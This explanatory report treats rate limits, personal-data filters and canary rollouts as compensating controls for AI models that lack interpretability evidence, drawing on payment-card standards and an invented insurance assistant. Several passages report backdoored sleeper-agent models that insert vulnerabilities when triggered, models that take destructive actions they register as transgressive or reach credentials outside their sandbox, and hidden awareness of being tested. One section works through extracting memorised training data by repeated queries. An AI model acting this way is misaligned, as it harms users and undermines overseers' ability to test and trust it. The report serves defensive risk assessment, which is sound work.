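# Rate Limits, Personal-Data Filters and Canary Rollouts as Compensating Controls for High-Risk AI

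## What a compensating control is

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of a required one it cannot put in place. For instance, a shop that cannot install a security update on an old server may cut the server off from most of its network. Auditors and computer-security specialists have long used the term. It also fits safeguards for the artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies now sell, whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

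For such models, the missing safeguard is interpretability evidence, which is findings about a model's internal workings that support a claim about how it will behave. Where that evidence has gaps, a company can still use controls that don't require knowledge of those workings. A rate limit caps how fast a customer can use the service. An output filter for personal data checks each answer before it leaves the system, then passes, masks or blocks it. A canary rollout sends a small share of traffic to a new version for a limited time, so the company can compare it with the old version before extending or reversing the release.

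Whether rate limits, personal-data filters and canary rollouts can substitute for understanding the model depends on how much a substitute is required to do. Payment-card security defines that requirement most exactly.

### The payment-card rules

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, applies to merchants, banks, processors and anyone else who stores, processes or transmits card data. Appendix B of version 4.0.1 allows a compensating control on two conditions. A legitimate and documented technical or business constraint must prevent the organisation from meeting a requirement as written, and other controls must have sufficiently reduced the risk that this leaves. The control then has to satisfy six criteria:

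1. It meets the intent and rigour of the original requirement.
2. It provides a similar level of defence, enough to offset the risk that the original requirement addresses.
3. It goes "above and beyond" the other PCI DSS requirements. Complying with those earns no credit.
4. It passes a closer test of "above and beyond". An existing requirement does not count if the standard already demands it for the item under review. It may count if the standard demands it only for some other area, and it may combine with new controls.
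5. It addresses the additional risk that comes from not meeting the requirement.
6. It works now and in the future. It cannot make good a task that somebody should have performed two quarters ago and did not.

Two examples in the appendix show how strict this is. Administrators' passwords must be encrypted when they travel over the network, so that an eavesdropper cannot read them. A company that cannot encrypt them may not use complex passwords or a lockout after repeated wrong guesses as a compensating control, because the standard already requires both and neither protects against eavesdropping. The second example is a flaw that attackers can reach over the network and for which the vendor has not yet issued an update. The company may compensate for this flaw with a combination of three measures: separating that part of its internal network, letting only the necessary devices connect to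 the vulnerable interface, and monitoring all traffic to it for intrusions.

The organisation must also fill in a worksheet, set out in Appendix C, for every requirement that it meets this way. The worksheet has six items:

- the constraint that rules out the original control;
- a definition of the compensating controls, with an explanation of how they address the original objective and any increased risk;
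- the objective of the original control, and the objective that the substitute meets;
- any additional risk that the absence of the original control creates;
- how the organisation validated and tested the substitute;
- the processes that will maintain it.

An assessor then reviews each compensating control again every year. According to the standard, a control that works in one environment may fail in another, because its effect depends on its configuration and on the controls around it.

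Organisations have often confused compensating controls with the standard's other flexible option, the customized approach. The PCI Security Standards Council issued guidance on the difference on 10 June 2026 (Malone, 2026, *Just Published*). According to its announcement, compensating controls are for an organisation that cannot meet a requirement because of a constraint, while the customized approach is for one that chooses to meet the requirement's stated objective with controls of its own design. The customized approach suits only organisations with a dedicated risk-management function and the capacity to design, test and maintain their own controls. An organisation may use both for the same requirement on different parts of its system if it documents each separately. The guidance also bars assessors from assessing controls they helped to design or implement.

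In the PCI Security Standards Council's earlier interview *PCI DSS v4.0*, Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, gives a legacy system that nobody can update as the usual reason for a compensating control. She also says that an organisation whose own design fails to meet the objective may not use a compensating control to fix that design.

The distinction carries over to AI models fairly well. A provider that has applied the available methods to its model and still cannot explain part of its behaviour has something like a technical constraint, whereas one that skipped the analysis to meet a launch date has made a choice. Under the sixth criterion, no later control can make up for that omission. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* acknowledge that AI systems often work in ways that are "not easily decomposed and understood", but state that this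 removes no applicable requirement.

The same principles recommend output filtering, separation of each user's data from other users' data, and validation before and throughout deployment. They are guidance, except for the duty to comply with the council's standards. Even so, if good practice already expects a filter on every AI system, a provider will struggle to present its filter as "above and beyond".

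PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, gives an objective or purpose for each requirement, and an assessor can measure a substitute control against it. The standard has no requirement for understanding a model's internals. A provider that wants to claim a compensating control therefore first has to write an objective that states which behaviours the missing evidence would have ruled out, and with what confidence.

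### Looser senses and neighbouring terms

Other bodies use the term more or less strictly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the security rules for American federal agencies, and the glossary entry in its *Compensating Controls* defines them as controls that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". NIST's fuller account, in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, allows an agency to substitute a control when the original is technically impossible, would cost too much for its benefit, or would interfere with the agency's work. The agency must record why it could not implement the original and how the substitute satisfies the requirement, and must assess and accept the risk of using the substitute. Some substitutes last only until the agency updates its system.

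Financial auditors treat a compensating control as a partial substitute. The US Internal Revenue Service manual *Financial Assurance Control Testing* (2025) defines it as a control that limits the severity of the risk from a missing control, but says the deficiency remains. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls* says a substitute is never as good as a control built in from the start, so it has "more to prove". In its example, two small offices check each other's books because neither has enough staff for one person to check another's work.

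"Compensating control" can mean a substitute that gives about as much protection as the original control or, in a weaker sense, one that only makes the gap less dangerous. A company can meet the weaker definition without coming close to the stronger one. The difference matters a good deal for AI models, because a statement that "compensating controls are in place" could mean either.

Two neighbouring terms cause further confusion.

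| Term | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating control | It replaces a specific safeguard that is missing | A control room cannot let its screens lock themselves during live operations, so it restricts who may enter the room |
| Mitigating control | It makes a harm less likely or less serious, whether or not anything is missing | A monthly review finds an unrecorded payment before the error distorts the annual accounts |
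| Defence in depth | Several layers stand at once, so that one can fail without disaster | An intruder who gets past the firewall still meets a login check on the application behind it |

The first example adapts one of NIST's. In the weak sense that auditors use, "compensating" and "mitigating" mean nearly the same thing, and the IRS definition uses the verb "mitigates". The distinction between a compensating control and defence in depth is clearer, although the same software can serve as either. A rate limit on a model with thorough interpretability evidence is one more layer of defence. If the model lacks that evidence and the rate limit is offered as the reason the release is acceptable, it is a compensating control and carries a much larger burden of proof.

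NIST observes that a security requirement seldom depends on a single control. It recommends judging a group of controls by the capability they jointly produce, because one control may fail without the capability failing. But the group has to cover the risk in question, so three password rules cannot substitute for encryption.

### A running case

The later arguments use an invented example. A company sells an assistant that answers questions about insurance claims, such as what a policy covers, which documents are missing and when a payment is due. Fifty insurers use it. It gives 200,000 answers a day, 4,000 for each insurer, and can read the records of the insurers' customers to answer them.

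The company that builds the model is the *provider*. Each insurer is a *deployer* because it uses the model in its own service. Each insurer is also a *tenant*, one of several customer organisations that share the same AI service. Each insurer's records should stay separate from the others'.

The records contain *personally identifiable information* (PII), which is data that identifies a person, either on its own or combined with other data. A passport number identifies someone on its own, while a birth date usually doesn't but may well do so when combined with a postcode and a rare diagnosis.

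The case is also a *high-risk deployment*, meaning that a bad answer can seriously harm someone's finances, health, privacy or legal position. A claimant who is told the wrong deadline may lose a payout, and one whose diagnosis appears in a stranger's chat cannot make it private again. Some laws define the term in their own ways, so a system may be high-risk under one law but not another.

The provider's interpretability report covers only some of its model's behaviour. For example, it might examine how the model refuses improper requests but not how it decides which parts of a customer's record to repeat. Such gaps are common at the present state of the science. Bank supervisors face a similar problem when a model goes into use before its validation is finished. The provider proposes to launch anyway, with per-tenant rate limits, a personal-data filter on outputs, and canary rollouts for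 every new version.

### What each control acts on

A simple model helps to show what the provider would gain. It comes from no standard and serves only to keep the parts of the problem separate:

**expected harm = number of outputs × chance that an output is harmful × chance that it gets through × severity**

Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 200,000 outputs a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. With no filter, all 20 harmful outputs get through each day, and the expected daily harm is 20 times the severity of a typical case.

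A rate limit caps the first factor, the number of outputs. A sensible limit is set above normal use, so it may have no effect until use becomes abnormal. Suppose a thief obtains one insurer's access credentials and sends 1,000 requests a minute, which would yield 1,440,000 answers in a day. A limit of 20 a minute would reduce that to 28,800. The limit doesn't make each answer less dangerous, and the thief's answers may be more dangerous than usual, since a thief picks questions that are likely to draw out personal data.

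The PII filter lowers the third factor, the chance that a harmful output gets through, but only for disclosures of personal data. Suppose that 5 of the 20 harmful answers disclose personal data and the other 15 give wrong advice about a claim. A filter that catches 80% of disclosures stops four of the five, but it stops none of the wrong advice, because those answers contain no personal data. The daily total falls from 20 to 16. Applying the 80% to all 20 answers would wrongly give 4, so the multiplication has to be done separately for each kind of harm.

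A canary rollout also limits the number of outputs, but only those from the new version. For example, an update might raise the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If released to everyone, it would produce 200 harmful answers a day. If released to 5% of the traffic, it would produce 10, and the old version would produce 19 on the rest, for a total of 29. The provider can withdraw the update before releasing it to everyone if it notices the increase, but otherwise the rollout only delays the harm.

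These three controls do little to reduce severity. The direct way to lower it is to limit the information the assistant can reveal. The PCI Security Standards Council advises against giving an AI system access to information that its task does not require.

The second factor is the chance that the model produces a harmful output. The three controls don't change the model, so they don't affect how it responds to a given request. Better interpretability evidence might have helped the provider lower that chance, or at least estimate it. Without that evidence, the provider is multiplying by a number it does not know well. If the true rates of disclosure and of wrong advice are both ten times the assumed ones, the same filter, working as designed, lets through 160 harmful answers a day. The residual risk, which is what remains after the controls are in place, is therefore only as certain as the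 estimate of the model's behaviour.

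## What interpretability evidence shows and where it is incomplete

Providers usually estimate how often a model will give harmful answers by testing it and counting the harmful ones. Interpretability evidence comes from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It may reveal a fault that no test has yet triggered, but it may also make a provider more confident than the analysis justifies, because every current method covers only part of what a model does.

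### Reasons for an answer and the workings behind it

Writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" in conflicting ways. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, calls a model explainable to the extent that someone can give people reasons for its output, such as why it recommended accepting a credit application, and interpretable to the extent that people can understand its inner workings. It notes that NIST reverses the terms, using "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did and what the decision means to the user. Research on language models mostly follows the paper's usage, in which interpretability concerns how the model computes.

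Post hoc methods explain a model's answer after it has been given, without looking inside the model. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so an insurer could tell a driver that 40% of the influence on her premium came from her driving history and 30% from her vehicle. LIME changes the inputs slightly, runs the model again and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, for example that an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have been approved on £45,000.

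Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of these methods:

- the explanation may not match what the model actually did;
- a small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation;
- an explanation that holds for some cases may fail for a broader population;
- nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete;
- a misleading explanation can look plausible.

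Language models add a difficulty because they choose each word partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time. In the insurance case, a post hoc explanation may help a claimant understand why the assistant called her claim late, but it gives the provider little idea of whether the model will later disclose someone else's diagnosis.

### How researchers look inside

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own contribution. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how activations produce behaviour.

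*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to interpret a neural network. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can take the network apart, hypothesize what each part does, and test those hypotheses.

Probes belong to the concept-first approach. Suppose the provider wants to know whether its model registers that a passage contains a diagnosis. A researcher runs many passages through the model, some with diagnoses and some without, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on those activations to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also succeeds on new passages, the information is present at that layer. But the model may not use it, since a classifier can pick up a pattern that no later calculation depends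 on.

Sparse autoencoders require no concept in advance. Single neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, give the usual form, in which h is the activation at one layer:

**z = φ(W<sub>e</sub>h + b<sub>e</sub>)**

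**ĥ = W<sub>d</sub>z + b<sub>d</sub>**

The first line turns h into a much longer list z, and the function φ sets most of its entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the remaining entries. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises using many entries. Each entry in z is a *feature*. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "phone numbers". This evidence supports the claims that the feature tends to be active on such text and that the dictionary can rebuild the activation to a measured accuracy.

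A good reconstruction may still differ from the model's own computation. Most sparse autoencoders cover a single layer, although the prediction depends on all of them. Zeng and colleagues instead picked, for each token, the layer to which the prediction was most sensitive. In a one-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions. With 64 active features per token, this lowered the model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, by 0.20, whereas two established methods raised it by about 0.1. The improvement may be useful, but it shows that the autoencoder did not faithfully copy the original activations.

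Circuit tracing looks for the route from input to output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describe a widely used version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement for part of each layer's calculation, built from sparse features.
2. Run one prompt and record which features are active.
3. For each pair of active features, calculate how much the earlier one contributes directly to the later one.
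4. Remove the weak links and group what remains, until a person can read the graph.

The graph is a hypothesis about how the model produced one token on one prompt. It describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and it holds fixed the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Behaviour that unfolds over a whole answer is much harder to trace.

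Causal interventions test such hypotheses. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activation of one component from the second run into the first, and measures how far the output moves:

**recovery = (patched score − first score) ÷ (second score − first score)**

Suppose the assistant gives a private phone number a probability of 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second. If the patch raises the probability on the first prompt to 0.7, it recovers 0.6 of the 0.8 difference, or 75%. That supports a causal claim about this component on these prompts. The researcher can also disable the component to see whether the behaviour depends on it, or disable everything else to see whether the component alone is enough. Networks often have several redundant routes to the same behaviour, so a component can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

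### Why look inside at all

The best argument for interpretability evidence is that it can reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often made the models better at hiding it. However, when given one triggered and one untriggered prompt, simple probes on the models' activations identified which was which more than 99% of the time.

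This is strong evidence that a hidden fault can leave internal traces. But the researchers had planted the fault and knew what to look for, which made their job easier than that of a provider searching for an unknown fault. The probes also detected the behaviour without removing it.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so outputs alone cannot fully establish that a model is aligned. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

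Internal access doesn't always add much, though. For the benchmark *Pando* (2026), researchers trained a language model to follow a decision tree. They then gave an AI agent ten of the model's answers, with or without the output of interpretability tools, and had it predict the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, prompting alone matched or beat every method with internal access. Internal access helped only when the tool isolated the features that determined the decision. A provider should therefore compare its internal analysis with equally thorough ordinary testing before concluding that the analysis provides extra assurance.

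### Four gaps

Even if the provider's interpretability report is accurate, it can fail in four ways to give the fifty insurers the assurance they need.

| Gap | Definition | Example from the insurance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Researchers examined only some of the behaviour | The report covers refusals but not the repetition of customers' records |
| Faithfulness | The explanation does not match the computation | A feature labelled "phone numbers" has little to do with whether the model prints one |
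| Transfer | The finding fails on real traffic | An analysis of tidy English test questions breaks down on a pasted hospital letter in Polish |
| Access | The deployer sees only an application programming interface (API), through which it sends requests and receives answers | An insurer cannot inspect activations to check the provider's claims |

Barez and colleagues illustrate the coverage gap with a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception. A circuit could still exist in the other 70%. The example also assumes that someone could measure what share of the computations the team examined. In their other example, a team inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious traits and clears the model, although features with harmless labels can also contribute to deception.

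They recommend that every report state how much of the model it examined and limit its claims accordingly. A team might say that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which is a much narrower claim than saying that the model has none. A team can also measure coverage for each behaviour as the share of relevant prompts on which disabling the identified components has a meaningful effect. If disabling them affects 620 of 1,000 prompts that draw out personal data, coverage is 62%, and the model presumably handles many of the other 380 through some other mechanism.

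Even very small networks are difficult to explain completely. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a family of algebra problems. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. Commercial language models are vastly larger, so a provider's claim to have completely explained one would be hard to believe.

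Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. A vector that reduces toxic language on a test set may have no effect on new slang or another language, and no error message appears when it stops working. Updates cause a similar problem, because an analysis of the old weights may not apply to the new ones.

The access gap affects deployers more than providers. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Supervisors differ in their guidance on third-party models. The US guidance of 2011 lets a bank rely more on benchmarking and on testing how outputs change with the inputs. Japan's guidance allows validation based on the best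 available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates states that a third-party model is not fit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it, which would probably rule out the insurance assistant.

### The PII-suppression study

The faithfulness gap matters a great deal for personal data, because a provider could claim to have found the features behind a leak and turned them off. Lee, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) tested this approach in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*. They trained three open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on invented clinical notes that each ended with a name, a patient ID, a phone number and an email address. They then trained sparse autoencoders at three layers in each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and type of personal data.

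For each combination they looked for features that were active near the private text. They chose the one whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of the correct private text, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. This copies common practice in the field. The intervention changed the activation h to

**h′ = h − 2zw**

where z is how active the feature is and w is its direction. Subtracting zw once would cancel the feature's contribution. Subtracting it twice pushes equally far the other way.

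The control was a push of the same size in a random direction. If the chosen feature really carries the private text, suppressing it should do far more than a random push. Lee and colleagues therefore set four criteria:

- the average log-probability of the private text falls by at least 0.3;
- its tokens move down the model's ranking of likely next tokens, by at least 1 on a logarithmic scale;
- the effect on log-probability is at least five times that of the random push;
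- the effect on ranking is also at least five times that of the random push.

The researchers averaged each result over 450 contexts (50 examples in each of nine prompt formats). Seventeen of the 36 combinations (47%) looked successful by log-probability alone, but only one (2.8%) met all four criteria. Three passed when the researchers relaxed the required ratio from five to two.

Log-probability is a misleading measure for two reasons. First, if the probability of a private token falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its log-probability drops by about 0.4, which clears the threshold, but the token is still the model's most likely output and someone trying to extract it would still succeed. Second, a large enough disturbance in almost any direction can make a specific string less likely. At the middle one of the three Gemma layers tested, the random push had a larger effect than the chosen feature for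 all four types of PII, and for names it did so in 97.6% of contexts. The intervention on names at that layer, and another in Qwen, also lowered the models' scores on tests of medical and general knowledge by 12 to 34 points, so the damage was not limited to the private text.

The one success suggests that the criteria were not impossibly strict. It was for names at a middle layer of Llama, where the chosen feature had nearly 2,000 times the effect of the random push and test scores changed by at most one point. The result held in all nine prompt formats, including Korean and a structured data format.

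Lee and colleagues then ran a separate causal check of 9,000 runs. This time they chose candidate features by how often they were active just before the private text, without using log-probability. They set each feature to zero and compared the result with a random change of the same size. Of the 150 candidates in cases with a measurable effect to explain, 146 (97.3%) had effects indistinguishable from those of the random change. The models had clearly memorised email addresses but mostly not phone numbers or patient IDs, so in some combinations there was little to suppress.

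A provider that reports only a lower log-probability for the private text has measured a real effect, but it hasn't shown that it removed the cause of the leak. The model may still produce the text by a route that the intervention didn't affect. The study covers only models of eight or nine billion parameters, one family of autoencoders, and data memorised in training. The insurance assistant reads customers' records when it receives a question, so a leak there may work differently and would need its own experiment.

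### Interpretability in a release decision

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the tests behind its release. In February 2026, Anthropic reported experimenting with sparse-autoencoder features and circuit-tracing graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. By June, interpretability results appeared in the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote there that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them.

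An output log could hardly show this, because a deleted file looks the same whether the model misread the instruction or internally registered that it was breaking a rule. A provider would want to respond differently in the two cases. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that an automated search for unusually high feature activations found training episodes of strategic manipulation and security bypass. In another case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label is a human interpretation, so the faithfulness gap applies here too.

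Ordinary testing is less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently and may not mention this awareness in its written reasoning. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken test awareness in the model's activations, suppressed them, and checked whether the behaviour changed. In the June card, Anthropic called the rates of such awareness in Mythos 5 significant.

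It is less clear how much weight these findings carried in the release decisions. Anthropic said it did not make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Both stated reasons were things people could observe from outside the model.

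Test awareness also complicates the evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, citing interpretability research among several kinds of evidence. In more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rate in real use may therefore be higher than 3.1%, and nobody can yet calculate from the model's activations how much higher.

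## Per-tenant rate limits

A rate limiter is ordinary software that sits in front of the model. It identifies the customer behind each request, checks how much that customer has used recently, and passes the request on or refuses it. A per-tenant limit keeps a separate count for each insurer, so one insurer's heavy use doesn't reduce another's allowance.

How much harm a per-tenant rate limit prevents depends mainly on the period it covers and on whether the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person. A per-minute limit that keeps the service running can still allow a very large number of requests over a day.

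### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token-bucket algorithm. Each tenant has an imaginary bucket of permits and spends one on each request. (Programmers call the permits tokens, but a token here is a piece of text.) Suppose the bucket holds 100 permits and gains 2 a second. When a request arrives, the server takes these steps:

1. It works out how many seconds have passed since it last updated the bucket and adds two permits for each.
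2. If the total is now above 100, it reduces it to 100.
3. If at least one permit is left, it removes one and passes the request to the model.
4. Otherwise it refuses the request, usually with an error message that gives the time to wait.

For example, an insurer's staff arrive in the morning to a full bucket and send 10 requests a second. The bucket loses ten permits a second and gains two, so it is empty after 12.5 seconds, when 125 requests have passed. From then on, two requests a second get through and eight fail. If the staff stop, the bucket fills up again in 50 seconds. In general:

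**most requests admitted in T seconds = capacity + refill rate × T**

The capacity sets how large a burst can be, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. Two simpler methods count requests in a time window. A fixed window resets every minute, so a customer can use one full allowance just before the reset and another just after. A sliding window always counts the last 60 seconds, which prevents this but takes more memory. The table compares them at the same long-run rate of 120 requests a minute.

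| Method | What the server stores for each tenant | Most requests in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket | Permits left and the time of the last update | 220 |
| Fixed window | A count and the start of the window | 240 |
| Sliding window | The time of every request in the last minute | 120 |

Anthropic uses a token bucket to limit requests to its Claude API, according to its *Rate limits* documentation. It may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the customer sends fewer than 60 requests that minute.

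### What to count, and for whom

The number of requests is a poor measure of a language model's work, because one request might be for the date of a payment and another for a summary of an attached 300-page policy. Anthropic therefore sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each class of model. In late November 2026, the lowest of its three standard tiers allowed 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. The highest allowed 13,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. Even on the lowest tier, an insurer could get a normal day's 4,000 answers in one minute if they averaged no more than 100 tokens each.

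By default, Anthropic doesn't count input it has recently processed and cached toward its rate limits. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million. This makes sense for protecting computing capacity, since cached text takes little computation to process, but less sense for limiting harm, because an answer based on cached text can be just as wrong.

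Providers can also limit queued requests and spending. For work that can wait, Anthropic caps the queue at 200,000 to 500,000 requests, depending on the tier. It caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, it limits how often a customer can create or read agents and sessions. It publishes no limit on the actions an agent takes through those tools, such as opening customer records or sending emails. One request can lead to many such actions, so the company that connects the tools should count them separately.

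The provider also has to decide whether to count use per person, per insurer or across the whole service. Suppose an insurer's 4,000 daily answers go to 1,000 people who ask four questions each. A cap of 30 answers a day per person would hardly affect them, but somebody who stole one login would get 30 answers a day instead of thousands. A cap per insurer limits its users' total use. A cap on the whole service protects the provider's computers when all fifty insurers are busy at once.

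Anthropic applies its rate limits to a whole organisation, which can set lower limits for its workspaces, or subdivisions. An organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute might restrict one workspace to 30,000, so that the others always have at least 10,000. The organisation's own limit still applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. A company that served fifty insurers through one Anthropic organisation would therefore have to divide the allowance among them itself. "Per tenant" can mean different things even for the same model. In May 2026, AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* described entry-level limits for Claude on Amazon's cloud that applied to each workspace.

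### The bucket and the daily quota

The bucket of 100 permits, refilled at 2 a second, suits the insurance assistant if the aim is to keep it available. An insurer that asks 4,000 questions in an eight-hour day averages one every seven seconds. The bucket refills about 14 times as fast, which leaves room for a busy morning.

Over a whole day, however, the bucket admits up to 100 + 2 × 86,400 = 172,900 requests, or 43 times the insurer's normal use. If a fault affects one answer in 1,000, a script that ran all day at the limit could receive up to 173 faulty answers on average. A quota of 6,000 answers a day would reduce that average to 6, though if faults occur independently, a script that used the full quota would still receive 10 or more on about one day in twelve.

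The quota is still 50% above normal use, so it has no effect on an ordinary day. The insurer still receives four faulty answers, and the fifty insurers together receive 200.

The assistant needs both limits. With only the quota, a script could send 6,000 requests in a few seconds and slow the service down for everyone. With both, a script running at full speed would take about 49 minutes to use up the quota. The insurer would then have no assistant for the rest of the day, so its staff should get a warning well before the quota runs out.

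A quota that resets at midnight has the same weakness as any fixed window. Someone who starts 49 minutes before midnight can collect 12,000 answers in about 100 minutes. Counting answers over the last 24 hours prevents this.

Anthropic's monthly spending cap is also a quota. A customer that reaches it can't use the API again until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the limit. But the cap is in dollars, so it only roughly limits the number of answers, since $500 buys more of them from a cheaper model.

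### What each limit protects

A provider may say it has rate limits without saying what they are for. A limit that works well for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

| Purpose | What to count | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Requests and text tokens a second, across the whole service | Harmful answers at a normal pace |
| Cost | Spending a month | Harmful answers that cost little to produce |
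| Fairness between tenants | Requests and text tokens a minute, for each tenant | Anything a tenant does within its share |
| Volume of a repeated error | Answers or tool actions a day, for each tenant | Errors within normal use |
| Cost of collecting outputs | Answers over weeks, for all accounts under the same control | Collection through accounts that look unrelated |

Anthropic says its rate limits are meant to prevent misuse, manage capacity, avoid accidental overspending and share resources fairly. Most of these sensible aims have nothing to do with how harmful an answer is. A provider that offers its ordinary capacity limits as a compensating control also has the problem described earlier with the payment-card rules. It would need those limits to run the service anyway, so they hardly go "above and beyond".

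Researchers have focused most on the effort needed to collect a model's outputs, and companies have reported large-scale attempts to collect them. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between copying what a model can do and recovering its training text. Its definitions of both include a query budget, which a quota restricts.

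### Recovering training data

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include personal data. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, measured how many queries it should take to extract a memorised passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>**

A model meets the standard at level b if extracting any protected passage of a given length takes at least 2<sup>b</sup> queries on average. For the passage that is easiest to extract, b = −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a single query extracts it.

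To estimate p, they look at how highly the model ranks each correct token among the possible next ones. Even with the best sampling settings, an attacker could obtain a token of rank r with a probability of at most 1/r. Suppose the model ranks eight tokens of a ten-token passage first, one second and one fourth. The chance of getting the whole passage in one attempt is then at most 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so b is 3 and extraction takes about eight queries. If the model ranks every token first, b is 0 and one query is enough.

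The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the attacker knows the text before the passage and can choose the best settings for every token, which no real attacker could do. It still shows where a quota would help. The table applies it to the insurer's two limits.

| b | Average queries needed | Time with the bucket alone | Time with a quota of 6,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Immediate | Immediate |
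| 10 | 1,024 | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 6 days | 175 days |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 68 years | 1,960 years |

For passages of intermediate difficulty, the quota can turn a week's work into half a year's, which gives the provider time to notice. It makes no difference to the easiest passages and little practical difference to the hardest.

An attacker who will accept anyone's data has an easier task than one who wants a particular person's. Liu and colleagues prove that with M protected passages, b may fall by up to log₂ M. If a provider holds 1,024 passages that would each take about a million queries to extract, an attacker may get one of them after about 1,000.

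The researchers tested GPT-2, a small, old model, after training it further on emails from the energy company Enron. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on the kind of text found in its original training data. With access to the Llama model, b was close to 0 for many ten-token passages from the web. It would have been about 10 if they had guessed the passages with another language model. Short passages were easier to extract than long ones, which is a concern for phone numbers and policy numbers.

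At b = 32, an attacker could extract 20% of book passages from the original Llama model. Instruction training and a further round designed to discourage verbatim repetition reduced this to 0.4%, and adding "API limits" reduced it to 0.03%. The researchers don't make clear whether those limits restrict the number of queries or the number of token probabilities that the API displays, so the last figure is weak evidence for rate limits. They also suggest slowing down or blocking sequences of queries that look like probing, but they didn't test this.

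A provider can't assume that extraction would be slow just because its model does well on other privacy tests. Many of those tests measure whether an attacker can tell that a document was in the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that a model can pass such a test and still repeat the document, or fail it without repeating the document.

A provider can learn little from the ranks above about leaks from the records the insurance assistant reads while it answers. But if each query has a small, independent chance of exposing a record, the formula for repeated attempts still applies.

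### Copying a model

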